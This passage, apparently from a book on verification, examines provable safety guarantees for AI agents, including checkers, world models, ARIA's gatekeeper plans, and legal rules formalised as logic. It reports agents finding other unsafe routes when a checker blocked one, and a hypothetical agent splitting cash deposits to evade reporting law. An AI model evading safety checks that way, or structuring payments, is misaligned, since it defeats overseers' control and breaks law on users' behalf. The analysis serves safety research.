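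Garman introduced Greenlight by calculating that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. If errors are independent, the exact figure is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A checker can remove only the errors that break a rule. An agent that books a permitted flight on the wrong day has still failed, and an agent whose action the checker blocks has to find another way to finish.

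Dantas and colleagues use the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety rule. They ran one experiment on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, such as changes to orders and airline bookings. The enforcement system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings because agents found other unsafe routes when the system blocked one. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the verifier tax.

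The two percentages are compatible because they measure different things. If each unsafe action has a 94% chance of being blocked and an agent attempts ten of them in one task, the chance that all ten are blocked is only about 54%. A task also counts as a failure if the system blocks every unsafe action but the agent never finds a safe way to complete it.

Some of the failures behind the 5% figure would have happened without enforcement, and some of the agents' apparent successes without it would have involved unsafe actions. Measuring the effect of enforcement requires the same agents' safe success rate with the checker switched off. Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication. In CaMeL's tests on AgentDojo, the completion rate fell by only seven percentage points, but the benchmarks and measures differ, so the two results don't establish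 how much enforcement reduces task completion in general.

A checker can make recovery easier by reporting which condition an action failed and what approval would make it acceptable. A shield also supplies a safe alternative, but this requires a model of the surroundings good enough to show that the alternative is safe. If neither is possible, the agent can stop and ask a person. This preserves the safety rule but returns the work to the person the agent was supposed to help.

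### Lawful steps and an unlawful sequence

Some laws prohibit combinations of actions that are each lawful on their own. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer may deposit $9,500 in cash, but federal law makes it a crime to split a larger sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report. Suppose a shop has $38,000 in cash and uses an agent to arrange for a courier to take money to the bank. To avoid paperwork delays, the agent books four deposits of $9,500, two days apart. A checker that compares each deposit with the $10,000 threshold allows all four.

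A checker needs a record of earlier actions to detect this. Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write rules for the gateway, evaluates one request at a time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an extension whose rules can refer to earlier actions. For example, a Dogwood rule can require an approval before a sale or keep a running total below a limit.

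Even a rule that limits a simple total is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company sets a limit of $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so the checker allows all three. If the rule adds up requests, the checker blocks the third.

The version of Dogwood that AWS runs for customers would not connect the shop's deposits. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can look back at most 24 hours, and only within one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so it can restart the count by starting a new session. A developer would have to keep the longer record elsewhere, such as in the program that books the courier.

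Memory also makes the rules harder to analyse, because the automated reasoning tools for ordinary Cedar rules do not support Dogwood's conditions about the past. The checker still applies each rule to each request, but the developer can't use those tools to prove in advance what the whole set of rules allows.

Even a complete record of the deposits would not be enough to determine whether they were unlawful. A busy shop that deposits $9,500 in cash takings every two days would produce the same tool calls. The deposits are a crime only if their purpose is to avoid the report, and the checker cannot observe purpose. It could hold every deposit that brings the ten-day total above $10,000 until an employee approves it, but it would then hold nearly every deposit the busy shop makes.

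## Guarantees about effects in the world

Many rules forbid results such as injury or financial loss. Whether an action breaks such a rule depends on its effects, which a program that checks tool calls cannot detect. A proof about results needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions lead to effects. The shield for the water tank used a very small world model.

With a world model, the guarantee takes this form:

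for every w in W, Pr[ the effects of S in w satisfy φ ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here W, the set of ways the world might behave according to the model, replaces the set of attacks A, so W has to include everything an attacker might do.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building high-stakes AI systems around guarantees about their effects in the world. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves either that the system meets the specification in the world model or that the probability of failure is below some limit. The AI can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can establish that its behavior is safe.

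Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Part | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
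| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 2: a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 8: a search with a known limit on how much it has left unchecked | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

Level 5 requires no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A cap on the payments that pass through a gateway comes close to this level, since it doesn't depend on what happens to the money afterward. For rules about harm, a high level in one part cannot make up for a low level in another. For example, a flawless proof is of little use if a black-box AI decides what counts as harm.

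To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises against it.

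People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of actions a person might take, without predicting which one, and requiring a proof that covers all of them. This is a conservative over-approximation: the model allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. An attacker can be included in such a model as a person who may choose the worst action in the set.

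The world model can still be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. A small ε is hard to justify against an attacker, who will try to steer the system into situations where the model fails.

### The claim that proof is the only way

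Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued for a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*, that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under their proposal, powerful hardware would run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They expect this software to consist mostly of ordinary programs, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms and the proofs.

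Physical devices would require proofs too. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AGI to design and release a virus. A design program would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, chips would not run uncertified AI, DNA synthesisers would not make the sequence, and drones would not spread the virus.

Their main argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if no proof of a safety property exists, the property must have a violation, which a malicious AGI may find. This conclusion is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, because checking every state would be a proof, though perhaps an impossibly long one.

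The argument is weaker for the machine's surroundings. If the axioms allow more than can really happen, a property that never fails may have no proof. A proven property can also fail if the axioms leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, point out that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware. They also present guaranteed safe AI as one of several complementary lines of research.

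### Dickson's objections and the replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's supporters, calls Andrew Dickson's critique one of the two most substantive. Dickson starts from the fact that proofs are about symbols. Physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules from which a computer could derive what a deployed machine will do.

Omohundro replied that physicists have a complete account of the fundamental laws for everyday conditions, and that engineers can often prove useful limits without simulating every particle. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring has a constant total energy E, so it can never move further from its resting point than √(2E/k), where k is the stiffness of the spring. With E = 2 joules and k = 4 newtons per metre, the limit is 1 metre, however long the weight swings. If an attacker can push the weight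 but add no more than 1 joule in total, the limit rises to about 1.22 metres, whatever the pattern of pushes.

Few systems have such a convenient conserved quantity, and engineers often base their models on measurements instead of deriving them from fundamental physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification forbid the system from leaving the conditions in which current theories are known to be accurate. That seems a sufficient answer to Goertzel, since systems such as household robots operate within those conditions anyway, but it doesn't make biology or human behaviour any easier to model.

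Dickson thinks that the most serious threats are too complex to model at all. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do its harm. Supporters reply that a safety proof can address a narrower question. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one early application, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would need no model of the body. This is a good answer for pathogens on a list, but an attacker would choose a sequence that nobody had listed. In the same paper, they also propose an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection still applies to that proposal when the sequence is unlisted.

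Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Dickson's example is a 2024 map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took Google years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and to make conservative allowances for what remains unknown. A conservative model of a brain needs only a set of possible states that includes the actual one.

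It is hard to keep that set small enough to prove anything useful. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. If pedestrians in the model move at up to 3 metres a second, the car must slow down whenever someone is within 6 metres of its path. If they can sprint at 10 metres a second, the distance is 20 metres, and the car can hardly use a city street. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology for an AI that might manipulate people, and nobody has a convincing answer. It would be safe to assume that people might believe anything they read, but that assumption would rule out almost every conversation.

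Dickson also argues that no one has proved anything this strong about a deployed physical system. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely. Drones and self-driving cars also come without proofs that they will never hurt anyone.

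Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal does not promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Omohundro pointed to bridges, which engineers build with great confidence by following precise design rules. An AI could prove that a new design follows the rules. The history of bridges partly supports this argument. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers learned many of those rules from collapses, and bridges rarely face an intelligent opponent looking for weaknesses.

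Omohundro answers more generally that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. This response also defeats the argument from Rice's theorem. It works well for software and some hardware, such as a drone's controller, but designers can't simplify the environment a system acts in, such as the crowd below the drone.

Finally, someone has to confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Dickson expects this to require continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but they list formal models of tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

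### Perception contracts for cars and aircraft

Guarantees about moving vehicles are possible if engineers separate the parts they can model from the parts they can't. Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois and his colleagues did this for lane tracking in cars and for aircraft landing systems, as described in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A neural network uses the camera image to estimate, for example, how far the car is from the centre of its lane. A separate controller, which uses well-established technology, then sets the steering.

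Mitra's team first assumed that the vehicle would be safe with perfect perception, then worked out how much error it could tolerate. A perception contract states that the network's estimate will stay within that margin. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles an hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

A simplified lane tracker shows how the proof works. Let e be the car's true distance from the centre of the lane, in metres, with negative values to the left. The network's estimate is e + r, where r is its error. At each step the controller steers back by half the estimate, and wind or bumps move the car by some amount d:

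new e = e − (e + r)/2 + d = e/2 − r/2 + d

Suppose that the car must stay within 0.8 metres of the centre, and that d is never more than 0.2 metres in either direction. If the error r is at most 0.4 metres, then

|new e| ≤ 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8

A car that starts within the limit is therefore still within it after one step and, by induction, after any number of steps. The proof uses no information about the network except the size of its error.

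Mitra's team gives a separate, statistical guarantee that the network stays within the band. In February 2024, Nautilus reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the approach for landing drones on aircraft carriers, and that Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft that year.

A statistical guarantee depends on which images the engineers sampled. The sample can include rain, fog and glare, but an attacker who controls the image can choose one that would almost never occur by chance. In the example, suppose someone paints a false lane marking that makes the network's position estimate wrong by 1 metre. When the car is 0.8 metres to the right of the centre, the network reports that it is 0.2 metres to the left. The controller then steers further right, to 0.9 metres, and a gust can take the car to 1.1. The proof is still correct, because it showed only that the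 car stays in its lane if the error is at most 0.4 metres.

Engineers could try to extend the contract to cover attacks. A verifier might prove that the error stays within the band for every small change to an image, but the proof would not cover larger changes such as painted lines and stickers. Adding a second sensor helps more. If a camera and a radar each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together about once in a million cases. An attacker who can fool both at once makes the failures dependent, so this calculation no longer applies.

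Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing down the contract's assumptions and monitoring them while the vehicle runs. When an assumption fails, the perception system should report its result as unknown, and a simpler, verified controller should take over. This works well for fog, which a system can often detect, but a well-made false image may give no sign that anything is wrong. An attacker who can trigger the backup controller at will may also be able to stop the car without ever making it unsafe.

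### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of the wider proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It aimed to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

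In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the needed abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million to mathematical tools that those models could use.

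ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that the programme had hoped high-risk AI might not become openly available, and progress had proved this hope wrong. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to pass through it. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

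The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. In autumn 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed active and completed theory projects, many of them on languages for describing uncertain systems, and funding for cybersecurity work was still open. Some applied work on physical systems has continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses. This is useful preparation but still far from a guarantee that patients will receive their medicines.

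ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. The new field also avoids much of Dickson's critique, because a proof about a firewall can use the program itself as most of its world model, and its rules concern data packets. Ammann describes a good precedent, an earlier US military research programme in which testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The verified software, which included an operating system core called seL4, withstood the attacks, though the proofs did not cover how the helicopter flew.

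### Cheaper proofs and unproved assumptions

Verified software such as seL4 has been rare because proofs took experts an enormous amount of work, which grew quickly with the size of the program. AI is reducing that work. In 2023, the best result Tegmark and Omohundro could cite was an AI system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, and Philipp has used AI agents to write and verify entire proof checkers.

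A small program can check the AI's proofs, just as one can check the proofs that some network verifiers record. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker with only 300 lines of code. A correct checker will reject a false proof even if the AI is dishonest, which makes theorem proving an unusually safe task to give a powerful model. Verification can therefore become practical for ordinary software, and developers can repeat it after every update.

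The checker cannot verify that the world model is true. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people audit them. Ammann suggests that in sciences with uncertain causes, such as epidemiology, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency would show that the parts of a model do not contradict one another, but they could still all be wrong.

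AI can also help with the modelling by writing candidate models, deriving predictions for people to test, and looking for cases in which two specifications disagree. Dickson expected AI to help far less with modelling than with proofs, partly because experts have already spent decades on these models. AI has since progressed fast enough to make that forecast less certain, but a better model still needs observations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a broad statement of research goals, described verifiable world models as still challenging to construct.

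In the lane-tracking example, a modern prover could derive almost instantly that the error band must be no wider than 0.8 − 2d, which is 0.4 metres when d is 0.2. It could not determine that gusts on a particular bridge push the car by 0.3 metres, which would cut the permitted error to 0.2 metres. Engineers have to measure the effect of the gusts on the bridge, and their measurements will not include a driver who deliberately nudges the car.

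## Legal rules that have been written as logic

Lawyers and programmers have written parts of nationality, tax, benefit and traffic law as logical formulas. Some of this work comes with machine-checked proofs, but every proof starts from the formula rather than the statute. A proof that a car obeys traffic law therefore depends on how someone translated the law into a formula, which nobody can check with an instrument the way they can measure the wind for a proof that the car stays in its lane.

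### The British Nationality Act

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. The rule for people born in the UK looks roughly like this:

x is a British citizen if

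x was born in the UK on date y, and

y is on or after the date the Act came into force, and

a parent of x was a British citizen or settled in the UK on date y

The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it takes each rule whose conclusion is citizenship and turns the rule's conditions into new questions. It prompts the user for facts it can't derive, such as where Peter was born, and can list the rules it used to reach its answer.

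Statutes often give a general rule and then its exceptions. The program handles most exceptions with negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to show Q has failed. An exception therefore applies only if the program can show that it does. This is reasonable if the program has all the relevant facts and law. If an applicant conceals the fact that triggers an exception, the program will reach the wrong answer even though it has followed its rules correctly.

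Negation can also go wrong without any deception. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as a citizen "unless the contrary is shown". Suppose a program also uses negation as failure to decide whether the contrary has been shown. If both parents are unknown, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it concludes that neither does and refuses the child citizenship. Under the Act, the child should be a citizen. Sergot and colleagues avoided the error by requiring the program to identify both parents before it could conclude that neither qualified.

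Sergot and colleagues left vague terms as open conditions, so the program might answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. By December 1983, about 150 of the roughly 500 rules needed for the whole Act were running on a microcomputer. Nobody proved that the rules matched the Act. Sergot and colleagues compare the rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory, because one can derive consequences from axioms rigorously but has no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves.

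### Exceptions in tax and benefit law

Catala is a programming language designed to express general rules with exceptions. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) explain it in *Catala* with section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from the sale of a person's main home from tax, up to a limit. The general limit is $250,000, but a later paragraph replaces it with $500,000 for some married couples who file a joint return. A person who makes a $400,000 profit would normally pay tax on $150,000 of it, while a qualifying couple would pay no tax.

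In Catala's underlying logic, a definition has the form

⟨ e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c ⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are exceptions, j is the condition for the general rule and c is the rule's result. For the limit on tax-free profit, c is $250,000, j is always true, and the exception gives $500,000 when the couple qualifies.

| Exceptions that apply | Condition j | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | Either | The exception's value |
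| None | True | The general result c |
| None | False | No value |
| Two or more | Either | The program stops with a conflict error |

The last row matters for reliability because if a programmer adds the $500,000 limit without marking it as an exception, the program stops when both definitions apply instead of silently applying one. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) interpret a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and a missing value as a gap, but either could also be a programming mistake.

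Writing section 121 as logic forces people to settle details. The owner must have lived in the home for two of the last five years, and a tax regulation counts a year as 365 days, so the program requires 730 days. The program also lists periods of ownership and residence separately, because the two need not overlap.

Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F* to prove that the core steps of Catala's compiler, which turns Catala into an ordinary programming language, preserve a program's meaning. The proof doesn't cover whether the Catala program matches the statute, so for that they rely on a lawyer and a programmer working together, with each paragraph of law directly above its code. Using this method, they found a bug in the official software for French family benefits.

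Such a program has an advantage over a language model when the user is hostile. No wording can make it raise the limit to $600,000, because it accepts only dates, amounts and yes-or-no answers, though a taxpayer can still lie about the dates. Merigoux and colleagues also aim only at areas such as tax, benefits and pensions, where applying the rule is mostly calculation.

### Following distance, from statute to planner

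Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, turn this sentence into part of a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a language model. They define the safe distance as

d = v²/(2b) − v₁²/(2b₁) + v·t

Here v is the speed of the automated car and b is the hardest it can brake, while v₁ and b₁ are the same quantities for the car ahead. The reaction time is t. The formula adds the distance the automated car covers before and during braking, then subtracts the distance the car ahead needs to stop. The rule itself becomes a formula in temporal logic:

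G ( the other car is ahead → the gap is greater than d )

G means "at every moment". Lin and colleagues leave out a further condition for cars that have just cut in.

The regulation contains none of the numbers. Lin and colleagues set the reaction time at 0.4 seconds and the automated car's braking at 6 metres per second squared, and they assume that the car ahead can brake harder. These choices strongly affect the required gap. If both cars travel at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) and the car ahead can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the gap must be 75 − 45 + 12 = 42 metres. A reaction time of one second raises it to 60 metres. If both cars brake equally hard, 12 metres is enough with the 0.4-second reaction time. German drivers learn a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres an hour, which gives 54 metres here.

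Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017, is more cautious because it allows for the following car speeding up during its reaction time. If that car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds, the 42 metres in the example become about 46. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that researchers have put the RSS distance into temporal logic, and that Rizaldi and Althoff used a theorem prover to prove a safe-distance condition from the German regulations correct. Such a proof can show that the cars won't collide if they brake as assumed, but not that a court would accept a reaction time of 0.4 seconds. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that other groups have formalised selected rules for motorways, dual carriageways, intersections and shipping.

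In SanDRA, a language model receives a description of the traffic and ranks three pairs of actions, such as "accelerate" and "move to the right lane". The system translates each pair into temporal logic and adds the traffic rules. It then computes the set of positions and speeds the car could reach while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding the space that other vehicles might occupy. If this set becomes empty within the planning period of a few seconds, the system rejects the pair and tries the next one. If it rejects all three, the car follows a backup plan to a safe state.

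The computed set is deliberately too large, because finding the exact one is generally infeasible. An empty set therefore proves that the action won't work, but the action may still fail if the set isn't empty. A separate planner still has to find a path the car can drive, and the backup plan has to be available in case the planner finds none.

In one test, a user told the system to drive faster on the way to a junction. GPT-4o's first two suggestions would have led to a collision. Its third, to slow down and stay in lane, was safe but broke the law as formalised, because the car was already going too fast to restore the safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The system switched to its backup plan and stopped the car. Lin and colleagues had defined use of the backup plan as a valid reason for abrupt braking, so the stop was lawful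 by definition, though a judge would want to know why the car had been going too fast to brake gently.

They also compared SanDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver without formal checks, in three simulated motorway settings with 30 runs each. Every run lasted up to 30 time steps, and the rules covered safe distance, abrupt braking and speed limits.

| System | Runs without a collision | Average steps obeying the distance rule | Average steps obeying all three rules |
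|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% to 93% | 12.1 to 15.7 | 8.0 to 12.3 |
| SanDRA, allowing for all assumed behaviour of other cars | 100% | 19.6 to 25.0 | 13.1 to 16.5 |
| The same, with traffic rules in the check | 100% | 27.6 to 28.4 | 20.2 to 20.9 |

The most careful version still broke at least one rule in about a third of the steps, partly because most simulations started with the cars too close together, so the system had to brake hard immediately. This version used emergency actions in about a quarter of all steps and drove less distance. Listing the rules in the language model's instructions had only a minor effect on how often its suggestions were safe.

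The guarantee against collisions covers anything other drivers do within the assumed traffic rules and physical limits, including braking suddenly to cause a crash. When Lin and colleagues planned only for the most likely behaviour, one of the 30 runs in the most crowded setting ended in a collision, even though the check included the traffic rules. The guarantee also requires correct information about where the other vehicles are, which the simulator supplies. On a road, an attacker could violate these assumptions by hiding a vehicle from the cameras or driving in a way the assumed rules exclude.

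### A mathematical test for "singling out"

The formula for following distance fills in numbers that the law left open. Sometimes researchers have to define the legal concept itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. Anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used, "such as singling out", but the regulation doesn't define singling out. A company that publishes statistics about its customers, or a model trained on their records, may need to know whether the published statistics or model would allow singling out.

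*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, 2020) proposes a definition of singling out. An attacker sees what a company has released and writes a description, such as "a left-handed dentist born on 15 March". The attack isolates someone if exactly one record in the original data matches the description.

An attacker can write a description that matches exactly one person by luck. In a data set of 365 people, "born on 15 March" has about a 37% chance of doing so, even if the attacker has seen nothing. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so specific that they would almost never match anyone by luck. A release is secure if seeing it gives the attacker practically no better chance of isolating someone with such a description.

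They proved that differential privacy meets this standard. This technique adds random noise so that one person's record can change the probability of any result only slightly. They also proved that k-anonymity, an older technique, can fail. It blurs the records until each looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose ten people share a blurred record with so many details that hardly anyone else in the population would fit it. The attacker takes that record as a description and adds an arbitrary condition that holds for one person in ten. The chance that exactly one of the ten meets it is

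10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

This contradicts a 2014 opinion in which the EU's data protection authorities concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out. Cohen and Nissim argue that their definition is a minimum, so a technique that fails it also fails the legal test.

The theorem is correct, but a lawyer can dispute that last step. The law covers means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and the attacker's description may be an odd combination of conditions that wouldn't help anyone find the person. The definition also assumes that records are drawn independently from one population, but the records of family members are not independent. Passing the test is even less conclusive, because the 2014 opinion lists two further risks: linking records about the same person and inferring new facts about them.

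### Treating similar applicants alike

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave a definition of individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For a model that gives applicants a score f, one version is

for all applicants x and x′: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′)

where d measures how different two applicants are and L limits how fast the score may change. A common special case requires that changing only an applicant's ethnicity or sex never changes the decision. A verifier can try to prove this for all applicants at once by comparing two copies of the network, as for global robustness. Many credit and hiring models are small enough for this, with perhaps a few dozen inputs.

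A model can pass this check and still discriminate unlawfully. Suppose a lender uses

score = 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.4 × district

where district is 1 for some areas and 0 for others. Ethnicity isn't an input, so changing it provably has no effect. But if 20% of one ethnic group and 90% of another live in the favoured districts, people with the same income and debt will differ by 0.28 points on average between the groups. EU law on racial equality also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. The lender may still have a defence if the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. No property of the network alone can settle that.

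A lawful system may also fail the check. EU employers must make reasonable accommodation for disabled applicants, which can mean giving them extra time on a test. A verifier that requires identical treatment would report the extra time as a violation.

The more general definition moves the dispute to the choice of d. Someone has to decide whether two years spent caring for a child make an applicant different from one who worked throughout, and the verifier will accept either answer.

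### Translation by AI models

People wrote all the formulas above by hand, which is slow. Autoformalisation uses an AI model to translate a rule from ordinary language into a formal specification. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for verifying agents and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct.

Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower one is for GPT-4o, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B after training on the task. The models had to translate descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms. A planning program could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but most described the wrong problem. Some of the errors were in formatting, because the models kept adding type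 labels that these puzzles didn't use. Models have improved enormously since 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's error rates, and the gap between valid and correct translations is the more lasting finding.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 500 real problems in software projects. For each problem, the model had to write a formal specification of the correct behaviour from an informal problem report and the existing code. Three AI auditors then checked the specification for faults and accepted or rejected it by majority vote. They rejected 39% to 54% of the specifications, depending on the formal language. Ma and colleagues treat these verdicts as evidence, not proof, because the auditors can be wrong.

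The specifications' most common fault was leaving out behaviour that the problem report required. They were usually right about the functions they did describe. The model solved about 95% of the problems when given a correct specification, up from 85% without one. Writing its own specification gave it no real advantage.

Omission is a serious risk with statutes because a later paragraph can cancel an earlier one. Section 121 grants the tax exemption, then in a later paragraph withdraws it from people who used it for another sale in the previous two years. Ma and colleagues also knew the correct repair for each problem, which let them build reliable specifications. A new statute has no such set of known answers, though official worked examples and court decisions can serve as partial tests.

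Published figures for statutes mostly measure something easier to achieve than correctness. Heydari and Leowald cite a 2025 study in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's translations of French tax law were syntactically valid Catala. They take this to show that the approach is feasible, but a syntactically valid program can still compute the wrong tax. They also propose a verifier for the translations and want to use its results to train legal AI. As they describe it, the verifier would check that operations apply to the right kinds of object, that every input produces an output and that no rules conflict. A translation with a limit of $520,000 instead of $250,000 would pass all of these checks, so training on the results could reward such mistakes.

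A wrong translation can therefore lead to a valid proof that a system follows the wrong rule. Suppose an AI model translates section 121 but omits the paragraph about earlier sales. A verifier could then prove that a tax assistant grants the exemption exactly when the translated rule allows it, whatever the user types. Someone who sells a home every year, and owned and lived in each for long enough, could still claim the exemption each time without tricking the assistant.

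One way to catch such mistakes is to produce several translations independently and have a solver search for a case where they disagree. One translation might read "two years" as 730 days and another as the same date two years later, which is 731 days if the period includes 29 February. The solver would find a homeowner with exactly 730 days, and a lawyer could look up the regulation. Heydari and Leowald report that researchers outside law have reached 99% soundness by comparing translations this way. But if every translation leaves out the paragraph about earlier sales, the solver finds no disagreement.

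## Vague terms, exceptions and disputed facts in law

Better translation would remove many of the mistakes that AI models make when they turn statutes into logic. It would not help with a statute whose meaning nobody has settled. The argument against provable legal compliance starts from that problem:

1. A proof that a system obeys a rule needs a specification fixed before the system acts.
2. Courts and officials settle the content of many legal rules only when they apply them to a case.
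3. So no proof made in advance can show that a system will obey those rules.

Both premises are largely true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a specification can permit less than the law does. A system that stays within such a specification can be lawful even if nobody knows exactly where the law's limit lies. How far this helps depends on the rule and on who supplies the facts.

AI agents are not legal persons, so legal duties generally fall on the people and companies behind them. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that an agent acting without human oversight will still, in practice, either comply with the law or violate it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow the law, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest holding an agent to the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing.

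### Vehicles in the park

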